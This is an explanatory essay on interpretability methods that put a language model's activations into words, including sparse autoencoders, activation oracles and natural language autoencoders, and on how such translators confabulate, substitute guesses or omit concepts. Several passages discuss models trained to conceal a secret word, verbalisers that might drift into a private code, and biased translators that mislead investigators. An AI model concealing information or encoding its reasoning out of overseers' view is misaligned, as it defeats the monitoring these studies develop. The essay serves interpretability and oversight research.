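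A new word is no use to people until they learn what it stands for. The best evidence that they can learn this comes from chess. Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, for concepts that human players did not have. They taught some of these to four grandmasters, who had all won world titles. The grandmasters learned from example positions and the program's moves, much as people learn many ordinary words from examples. But they were also about as close to the program's level as any human can be, so their success is weak evidence about anybody else. Hewitt and colleagues similarly say that a new word should refer to something just beyond what the learner already understands.

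Teaching a new word to a model is easier. Researchers add one entry to its vocabulary, with its own list of numbers, and adjust only that list until the word produces the behaviour they want. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small model, Gemma, new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. On average, the new words moved Gemma 92% of the way from its usual answers towards the examples it had learned from.

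They then asked Gemma what the new words meant, and tested its replies by putting them into requests in place of the words. This gives a rough measure of what is lost when a concept goes into existing English:

| What the request contained | Average share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| The new word | 92% |
| A description, condensed by a second model from Gemma's answers | 83% |
| The best single English synonym | 39% |
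| The synonym that Gemma gave most often | 25% |

On average, a paragraph of ordinary English did nearly as well as the new word, but not in every case. For a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the paragraph closed only 32% of the gap, while the word itself closed 103%.

Some of the synonyms worked on models but made no sense to people. One new word stood for single-sentence answers, and Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini, a different model, whose typical reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. The word passed the test, but a person told that the concept meant "lack" would have learned almost nothing. The experiment provides little evidence about concepts that people don't have, because the researchers chose all seven kinds of answer themselves.

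### Content that a model does not put into words

A model may also use information that it cannot report. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) chose a direction in a model's activations and ran sentences about moral and immoral behaviour through the model. They labelled each sentence 1 or 0 according to how far its activation lay along that direction. The model then read a series of labelled sentences and had to label a new one.

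The model did best when the direction separated moral from immoral behaviour, a distinction people have a name for. It did less well on directions with no obvious meaning, especially those with less variance. In all cases it did worse than an ideal observer with direct access to the activations, so the activations contained information that the model failed to report. The successes are harder to interpret because each label depended on the sentence, so the model could have learned the pattern from the sentences without monitoring its activations. Other evidence on whether models can report their own states is mixed, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026).

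People may still be able to describe a computation that is missing from a model's own explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, an internal component that responded to sums near 92 did part of the work. Claude was asked how it had found the answer, and its explanation contained steps it had not used. But "a component for sums near 92" is a good English description, and the researchers who looked inside the model were able to write it.

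Pierucci and colleagues consider a harder case, in which no human concept fits. They imagine a component that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected chord, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "A broken expectation" covers all four, but the component might track something more specific that people have never had a reason to name.

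A counting argument supports the possibility of concepts that have no name. If a system can be in *N* different states, there are 2^*N* ways to divide the states into those that have some property and those that lack it. With only 300 states, there are already more properties than atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these properties have no description much shorter than a list of the states, but nearly all are also arbitrary groupings that no model would use. The argument shows that many nameless concepts could exist, but not whether trained models contain any.

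Research so far gives little evidence either way about how much models' concepts overlap with human ones. Researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models, such as refusal, sentiment and truth, but most of their methods start from a concept that a person has already named. Models learn mainly from human writing, which is a good reason to expect a large overlap.

### Can anything be untranslatable?

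In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist studying a language unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the *same* as that one, but first she has to translate "same", and she can keep any of the three translations of "gavagai" by changing how she translates that word.

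Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers would ever say and still disagree with each other. He also held that there would be no fact about which manual was right. Noam Chomsky objected that the same is true throughout science, where the evidence never determines a single theory. Quine replied that the problem goes further in translation, because the choice between manuals would remain open even if all the physical facts were settled.

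The Texas component from the Dallas experiment, for example, could be read as "Texas" or as "the state whose capital is Austin". Both readings fit the results, and the swap with California does not distinguish between them. Further experiments might, because researchers can look inside a model and change it, which gives them more evidence than Quine's linguist has. But if Quine is right, some rival readings would fit the results of every experiment. A translator's choice between those readings would be neither true nor false, and readers could ask only that it be useful and consistent.

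Thomas Kuhn's argument concerns whole groups of terms. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called successive scientific theories *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common language into which both can be translated without loss. Chemists in the 18th century believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and Joseph Priestley called the gas he had isolated "dephlogisticated air". A modern reader can often substitute "oxygen", but "dephlogisticated air" gets its meaning from "phlogiston", which has no modern equivalent.

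Kuhn thought people could still understand old science despite this. In a later essay, *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he distinguished translating a language from learning it. A historian can learn to use "phlogiston" as Priestley did, and can teach others to do the same, even though no modern phrase can replace it. The grandmasters did something similar with AlphaZero's concepts. If Kuhn is right, the best account of some machine-generated theories will be more like a language course than a summary, and readers will need more time for it.

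Donald Davidson thought the idea of a wholly untranslatable scheme of concepts made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asked what could show that an activity was a language if nobody could translate any of it. He argued that calling its sentences true but untranslatable requires an idea of truth independent of translation, which nobody has. Translation can partly fail, but people can identify such failures only against a large background of agreement. Even then, no sharp line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. Davidson noted that Kuhn himself used the language that followed a scientific revolution to explain what the world was like before it.

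Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument makes reality depend too much on human abilities. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could never understand much of what adults know, and a philosopher among them who used the argument would wrongly conclude that there was nothing more to understand.

Davidson's argument is about languages, and an activation isn't an asserted sentence. Researchers can show that an internal state affects a model's answers without translating it, so their evidence of structure doesn't depend on putting it into words. His argument does give reason to doubt that such a state should be called a "concept" or a "meaning" when nobody can say anything about what it represents. It also implies that translation is unlikely to fail completely for models trained on human text, since they share so much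 with the people who wrote it. A mostly good translation that goes wrong at a few points is more likely.

### Useful falsehoods

So far every loss has counted against a translation, but Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that some departures from the truth help people understand. Her best-known example is the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but physicists use the model because it shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in real gases. A complete description of every molecule would be more accurate but would make that pattern much harder to see. Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and denies that they are only stopgaps until the full truth is known.

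The ideal gas law is accurate only within limits. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, it is wrong by about half a percent. When the gas is squeezed into a fiftieth of the space, its pressure is about a fifth lower than the law predicts, because the attraction between its molecules is no longer negligible.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, holds that an idealisation helps by showing what makes no difference, rather than by being false. Treating the molecules as points conveys that their size doesn't matter here, which is true. The two accounts have much the same consequence for a translation. A physicist knows that real molecules have a size and roughly when it starts to matter. Someone who took the ideal gas model literally would make the same predictions at ordinary pressure, but would have no warning before they failed.

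### When a loss is harmless

A loss is harmless when the reader knows what the translator dropped and doesn't need it for her purpose. A biologist who knows that a flat map's distances are unreliable can safely use it to look for cell types, but not to judge which method mixes cells better, because that depends on the distances. A reader who doesn't know what is missing may never need it, but she can't count on that.

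To tell the reader what was dropped, it is usually enough to name the kind of information, without putting it all back. For example, "Ignore the distances between clusters" covers every such distance on the map. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists the usual faults of such maps, which can exaggerate differences between groups, hide how densely cells are packed, and suggest paths of development that do not exist. It also presents software that displays the distortion, so that a biologist can see which parts of a map to distrust.

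A single score is much less useful because it gives only the size of the loss. If a description captures 70% of the variance, the missing 30% could be noise, or it could include the network's answer to the harder of the two questions it was trained on.

A translator cannot say what kind of content is lost when that content has no name. It can still report when the state that carries the content is active and what that state does. The reader then knows roughly where the description has a gap, but she may be unable to judge whether the missing content matters for her purpose.

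## How does an AI put another model's internal states into words?

The oldest of the main methods splits an activation into parts and names them, without writing sentences. Later methods train a language model to answer questions about an activation or describe it freely, which allows a fuller translation but gives the model more opportunity to confabulate.

### Naming the parts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called *features*. Its first half, the encoder, scores how strongly each feature is present in an activation and replaces negative scores with zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

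‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt version, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the scores. The first term is the squared error. The second is a charge on every score above zero, at a rate set by λ. Because of this charge, the network learns to use only a few features at a time.

An encoder can separate concepts that overlap. In the earlier example of three concepts packed into two dimensions, a single active concept gave scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing the negative scores with zero leaves only the active concept. When two concepts are active, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same step leaves the right pair, but at half their true strength.

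In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one word-piece, and together they captured at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million word-pieces, so perhaps 12 million were in use.

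Features come without names, so somebody has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it after what they have in common. For one of Claude's features, almost all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Similar bridges and other tourist attractions activated it more weakly, and so did pictures of the bridge, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

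Nobody can label millions of features by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a system, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), in which one language model writes a label for a feature from examples. Another model uses the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the label's score depends on how often those predictions are right. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labelling 540 features this way cost about $5, and scoring the labels cost another $45. At that rate, labelling and scoring 34 million features would cost about $3 million.

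A good score does not prove that a label is right. As Šekrst and Geld note, the OpenAI researchers who introduced this kind of test warned that it cannot distinguish what a feature responds to from something that tends to occur with it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and recommend treating every label as a hypothesis. They consider the evidence for a label weak if it fits only selected examples, and stronger if it also excludes near misses, which for the bridge feature would include texts about other red suspension bridges. They also cite an experiment in which features from models with randomised weights sometimes scored about as well as features from trained ones.

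An inactive feature can mislead too. In what researchers call *absorption*, a specialised feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for cities might stay at zero on the word "Paris" because a feature for Paris already carries that information. Anyone reading the list of active features could wrongly conclude that the model was not treating Paris as a city.

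### Asking questions about an activation

A list of active features can include "Russian" and "user" without making clear whether the user is Russian or is asking about Russia. To find out, researchers can ask a language model about the activation directly. The model turns each word-piece of its input into a list of numbers, so researchers can put the activation in place of one of those lists and add a question in ordinary words. Models can sometimes answer without being trained for this task, but training helps a great deal.

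Training questions with known answers are hard to find. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt developed a method for producing them called LatentQA. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, they gave the target model prompts, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, that were designed to put a particular attribute into its activations. An ordinary language model wrote each prompt, along with a question about the attribute and the answer. Another model then learned to give that answer from the target model's activations.

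Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this into a general-purpose question answerer. Their oracle adds the activation *v* to the numbers *h* already at a placeholder in its input:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of *h*, so if the vector at the placeholder has length 10, an activation of length 250 shrinks to length 10. The oracle can therefore accept activations of very different sizes from different layers without separate adjustments.

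The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were LatentQA questions about the instructions given to a model. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 word-pieces that came before or after the activations it received. Any text can supply examples of this last kind, so nobody has to write questions for them.

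Karvonen and colleagues based some of their tests on information that was not in the input text. In one, they used models that other researchers had trained to play a game in which the model hints at a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. They also trained models on invented biographies and then gave them only a person's name. The oracle could identify details such as the person's favourite food from the resulting activations about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These results show that an oracle can read real information from an activation, but most of its answers were wrong. It had not been trained to express uncertainty, so it often answered even when it had little information.

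A correct reply is harder to interpret when the answer is in the input text, because the oracle may have roughly reconstructed the text and answered from that, as any model could have done by reading it. Researchers call this *text inversion*. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that LatentQA encouraged both this shortcut and guessing, because many of its answers were hard to find in the activations. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the first part's activations.

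An oracle trained on the new questions gave less vague answers, but it initially invented more details, apparently because it was making more specific claims. Further changes, including giving it activations from five layers instead of one, raised its score for avoiding invented details from 69% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues still found that oracles often confabulate.

They also tried asking the oracle the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. In the secret-word game, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but the oracle then answered only 19% of the time, so correct answers fell from 47 to about 18 per 100 questions.

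### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and training one on questions requires researchers to know some of the answers. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

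A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts with three copies of the same language model. The *target* is the model under study and does not change. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt for a description, with one of the target's activations in place of a word. The *reconstructor* receives only this description. It keeps the original model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and adds a final calculation that turns its own last activation into an estimate of the target's.

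Both models train to reduce the same loss, the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

over many activations *h* and their reconstructions *ĥ*. The reconstruction score compares this loss with the error of always guessing the average activation. If the average guess has an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7, or 70% of the variance.

The reconstructor learns in the usual way. Each training step calculates how a small change in each internal setting would affect the error, then adjusts the settings to reduce it. This does not work for the verbaliser, because it chooses the words of its description at random according to a set of probabilities. A small change in those probabilities usually leaves the words, and therefore the error, unchanged.

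The verbaliser therefore learns by trial and reward, a process called *reinforcement learning*. Suppose it writes four descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor's errors are 0.20, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.16. The second and fourth errors are below the average of 0.17, so training makes the words of those descriptions more likely and the words of the other two less likely. The reconstructor also trains on the same batch, and then both models move on to new activations.

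### Keeping the text readable

This loss does not require the description to be readable or true. If the verbaliser wrote "teapot" for every activation about Korean history, the reconstructor could learn that "teapot" meant Korean history, and the reconstruction would be just as good. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, since their loss does not require features to match human concepts. But a false description is harder to spot than a meaningless feature, because a fluent false sentence looks the same as a true one.

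Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the text readable in two ways. The first was a *warm start*. An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at each of those points. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave the two models a shared language but also taught them Claude's guesses about what goes on inside a model.

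The second measure was a penalty on moving too far from the warm start's style of writing. At each word, training compares the verbaliser's current probabilities with the ones it had after the warm start. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

Σ p log(p/q),

where *p* is a word's current probability, *q* is its earlier probability, and the sum covers all possible words.

Suppose the warm-started verbaliser would write "historical" at a given point in its text 50% of the time, and after further training it does so 90% of the time. Counting all other words together, the penalty is about 0.37. If the further-trained verbaliser instead writes a meaningless string there 90% of the time, and the warm-started one had a one in 10,000 chance of writing it, the penalty is about 8. Training multiplies the penalty by a small weight, such as the 0.01 used in *Evaluating and Improving Natural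 Language Autoencoders*, and subtracts the result from the reward.

The penalty discourages gibberish but not falsehoods. If the warm-started verbaliser's descriptions of texts on Korean history often included a particular king, later descriptions can include him with little penalty, whether or not the text mentions him.

The warm start seems to have been necessary. In some early runs without it, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score went up. The finished NLAs show little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a code would probably emerge if training went on long enough.

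### What training improves

After the warm start, the reconstruction score is typically between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took more steps than the last. Outside Anthropic, the developer ceselder reports a similar result in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, with a rise from 53% to about 78% in 800 steps.

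The descriptions improved much less than the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they could tell what information an activation was likely to contain. Results improved on all five, though some only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so the warm start had already provided nearly all of its ability. The missing information may not have been in the activation, or it may have been hard to put into words.

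Writing quality fell steadily during training. This may be because the reward used the logarithm of the error, since informal experiments without the logarithm produced noticeably better writing at the same reconstruction score. The rate of false claims about the input text was substantial at the start and stayed about the same throughout, so reinforcement learning probably didn't cause them.

The warm start is a likely source of invented details. Claude could see the text when it wrote its summaries, and it often quoted phrases and names from it. The verbaliser learned to write in the same detailed style but has only a single activation, so it may make up a name when the activation doesn't contain one.

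### Why a model answered in Russian

In pre-release testing, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Researchers ran an NLA on the word-pieces of one such conversation, and the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the prompt mentioned vodka, which might otherwise have explained them. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

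They then searched the descriptions of five conversations for the names of languages. The model had switched to a different language in each one (Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish). In all five, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it, and they rarely mentioned other foreign languages. If the NLA had been inventing languages at random, the wrong ones would have come up more often.

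The pattern suggested that the model had learned to guess users' native languages from very weak clues. The researchers suspected the cause was faulty training examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The NLA's descriptions led the researchers to a hypothesis that nobody had thought of, and the training data then provided evidence that did not depend on the NLA. The descriptions did not mention faulty data. The researchers inferred this from a recurring theme, which could be right even if many details in the descriptions were wrong.

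### Korean history

Another test found false details in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, including one about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from the descriptions and judged them against each text. For the Korean text, one description included the claim that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the annals of the dynasty that ruled Korea for five centuries. The text was about records of that kind but did not mention this source.

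Claims about themes, such as that a text concerned the records of the Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims about particular people or exact details such as supposed quotations. Even the false claims were usually related to the subject, which makes them harder to notice. A reader who knows that the text is about Korean history will find a named Korean source plausible.

The researchers compared the description of each text's last word-piece with those of the word-pieces just before it, and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Oracles' answers were also more reliable when repeated. But a repeated claim can still be false, because a translator with a consistent bias will repeat the same mistake.

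The experiment also covered only claims about the input text. Anyone can check whether a text mentions a source, but not whether a model "suspects" or "plans" something. People most need an NLA for these claims about the model, and Anthropic warns that the same kind of error may affect them. Its researchers look for themes instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm their findings by other methods.

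### Changes since May 2026

The simplest way to reduce false claims is to penalise them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the descriptions by comparing them with the input text and its likely continuations, and these scores became part of the verbaliser's reward. When the researchers did this throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims but became vague.

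One of the texts came from an announcement by a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as prizes. An ordinary NLA attributed it to student groups at Berkeley and Loyola in Chicago. The NLA with the penalty produced "likely university setting involving students or program involvement", which is correct but gives very little detail.

Using the penalty only for a short final phase worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer. However, Claude was told to ignore any claim it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state. The NLA therefore makes fewer mistakes about the text, but its claims about the model's reasoning may be no more accurate.

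The same researchers fed activations from 28 layers at once into the verbaliser, along with a summary of earlier positions. The original design uses a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and can miss information that is clearer in other layers. With some of the models that conceal a secret word, an ordinary NLA revealed the word more often when given an activation from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on.

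Longer training did not help with everything. The NLAs' ability to reveal how the target had solved a maths problem peaked early and then declined, even though the reconstruction score kept rising. As with the low-variance features described earlier, the explanations can lose useful information if including it barely improves the score.

Even so, the descriptions can reveal things that a model does not report. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better still from the text alone, so the text did contain the information.

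Training a new NLA for every version of a model would be expensive, but may not be necessary. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA loses little of its reconstruction score when used on a lightly retrained copy of its target. Torrielli and colleagues tried this on copies that had learned to conceal a secret word, and the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

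Other recent methods return to a restricted choice of words. Anthropic's Jacobian lens looks for the internal pattern that makes a model more likely to say a given word at some later point. It then compares an activation with the patterns for every word in the vocabulary, which produces a list of words for each layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) similarly scores candidate phrases against the activation. These methods can rank the wrong word first, but they can't invent a story around it. The reader has to work out how the words are related, and may get that wrong.

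### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can express | Cost of reading one activation | Where confabulation can enter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled features | Concepts from a fixed list, with their strengths | One small calculation, after a single round of labelling | The labels |
| Activation oracle | An answer to any question a researcher asks | One answer per question | The answer, with the question as a cue |
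| NLA | Free text, including things nobody asked about | Up to about 500 word-pieces of text | Any part of the text |

A wrong feature label misleads readers in the same way each time, so correcting it once fixes every later reading. An oracle's answers or an NLA's descriptions can contain new errors each time, so finding one error does little to prevent the next. These translators are also large language models that can draw their own conclusions, so a description may contain a sensible inference that the verbaliser made but the target model never did.

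*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) tries to combine the first two methods. An encoder reduces the activation to a few active concepts, and the model that answers questions can use only those concepts. People can then check which concepts an answer came from, although the concepts still need labels.

Oracles are better for answering a specific question, while NLAs are better when researchers don't know what to ask. In the Russian case, it is hard to think of a question that would have led to the same discovery. If someone had asked an oracle whether the user was Russian, "yes" might have been a guess prompted by the question. Oracles are also sensitive to wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own, simple changes to a question changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a model's answer to a request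 about electronic locks.

NLAs take much more computation to train than oracles. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it took 90 hours on a newer chip. The reinforcement learning for an NLA on a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation. Describing every position in a conversation of 10,000 word-pieces would produce up to five million word-pieces of text, which would take a person about 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In practice, researchers translate only some of the positions and often have another language model search or summarise the results.

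## How can a translator select or distort what the reader sees?

If a translator invents a detail about Korean history, anyone can easily expose it by comparing the description with the text. Most of the ways a translator can mislead are harder to catch, and some involve no false statements.

### Answers from the translator's own memory

A model that translates activations has knowledge of its own. If an activation suggests a man called Mohammad Aziz, the translator can guess that he comes from Pakistan without finding out what the target model has learned about him. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether translators do this. The paper defines *privileged* information as information that can be found in a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

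The study tested two translators, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT is a model trained on LatentQA, the set of questions with known answers. Patchscopes needs no training and puts an activation into a copy of the model being studied, which then completes a sentence such as "The company which developed".

The first test came from earlier research. The target reads a short text, and the translator has to answer a question about it, such as what currency a country in the text uses or who makes a product. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, LIT was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama that read the text but had no activations. With Ministral 8B, another small model, LIT scored 61% and the text-only copy scored 68%. Patchscopes did worse than both.

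LIT was not given the text, so it must have got some information from the activations. To find out what, Li and colleagues trained another model to rebuild the text from the activations, then asked ordinary Llama the same questions about the rebuilt text. The average was again about 64%. LIT could therefore have achieved its whole score by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

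The next test used facts that only the target had been trained on. The researchers invented 72 people, gave each a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport, and trained the target on 500 short texts about each person. In one version the facts suited the names. In another the researchers shuffled them, so that Mohammad Aziz came from France and liked Argentine barbecue. In a third they made everything up, including a Gravos Brixuna from Veloria who plays zephyrball. The researchers then gave the target only "My name is" and a name, and the translator had to identify the person's country.

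| What the target had learned | Which answers counted as correct | LIT's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts that suit the names | What the target had learned | 72% |
| Shuffled facts | What the target had learned | 3% |
| Shuffled facts | The original facts that suit the names | 94% |
| Invented names and facts | What the target had learned | 0% |

In the shuffled version, LIT almost always gave the country that the name suggested, although the target had learned a different one. The activation may not have contained the country, since a model can process "My name is Mohammad Aziz" without retrieving where he is from. But in that case, a faithful translator would have answered that the country could not be determined.

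Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement by teaching the invented facts to the translator and not to the target. A faithful translator would have scored zero, because the target had no information about these people. LIT gave the invented answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact.

These were small models, and LIT's training was narrow. The activation oracle built by Karvonen and colleagues had much broader training and recovered some facts from invented biographies. In the secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues, copies of a model with different secret words read the same text, so the secret words that appeared in the NLA descriptions must have come from the activations. Translators can therefore report privileged information, but they can also substitute a guess, and a reader who sees only one fluent answer cannot tell whether it is privileged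 information or a guess.

The problem is harder to detect in an NLA. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that an NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target. The two therefore have the same background knowledge, so the verbaliser's guesses about the target will often be right. Those guesses will mislead mainly where the target has learned something unusual, which is what an investigator most wants to know.

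### What the training examples taught it to look for

The verbaliser learns what a description should contain from the warm start, in which Claude guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at some point in a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They accept that it introduces unknown biases, which they say they did not study carefully. As a precaution, they used mostly ordinary documents instead of chats, where Claude might second-guess how an AI assistant thinks.

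The prompt asked Claude to finish with the end of the text and invited it to quote examples. *Some observations about NLA explanations* suggests that this is why the last paragraph of a description always deals with the final word-piece, and why descriptions quote so much. Later training changes these habits little because, as Šekrst and Geld note, it balances the reward against staying close to the original style.

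A habit of quoting does little harm, but Claude was also instructed to choose the features that matter most for predicting the next words. A state that affects what a model does much later but has little effect on its next word would probably appear in few examples, so the verbaliser would have had little training in describing it.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only Claude's guesses. In one run they added the same sentence to every guess, the Roman senator Cato's call for the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. In another run Claude worked a love of Carthage into the content of the guesses. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions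 still mentioned the city.

They then asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but false. This had a much more lasting effect:

| Measure | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Final reconstruction score | 70% | 68% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations about equally well, but one made roughly ten times as many "plausible" claims, meaning claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged true of the text.

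The difference probably arose because praise of Carthage used up words without conveying anything about the activation, so training favoured removing it. A false claim that varies with the text can still help the reconstructor. Claude also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when instructed to make everything up, which may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. If this is right, training will remove a bias that carries no information but may keep a misleading label that the verbaliser applies consistently.

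The experiment used one small model and few documents, and even its ordinary NLA was poor. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of the claims about themes from Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. As far as published work shows, nobody has repeated the false warm start on a model as large as Opus 4.6.

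Training can also teach a translator to leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle can fail to name a concept that an activation contains, though it may give a related word or treat the right word as a fairly likely answer. An oracle's silence about a concept is therefore weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

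### Summaries that claim more than the study did

A model can change what a research paper claims when summarising it, even though having the whole text gives it less need to guess. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles.

A summary can broaden a study's conclusion by dropping a quantity, so that "75% of patients" becomes "patients". It can change the past tense to the present, so that a treatment that *reduced* pain in one trial now *reduces* pain. It can also turn a finding into advice, so that "patients benefited from this therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend this therapy".

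Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o for plain summaries, 65 of the summaries contained one. When they also told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Across the models that received both prompts, the request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, but making the models' choice of words less random cut the odds by 76%.

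Summaries by the three Claude models were not significantly broader than the originals, but LLaMA 3.3 70B added broad conclusions in about 70% of cases. Experts had also summarised the medical articles for a journal's news service, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

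Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether a summary went further than its source, not whether it was wrong, so an 80% rate of broad conclusions is not an 80% error rate. People often summarise in the present tense, and some general claims are justified. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. But newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so greater general ability doesn't guarantee better summaries.

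The trouble comes from statements like "A raises the risk", the sentence about the disease. Linguists call them *generics* because they describe a whole category without saying how many members they cover. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and warns that such sentences invite overgeneralisation, especially when scientists and the public interpret them differently.

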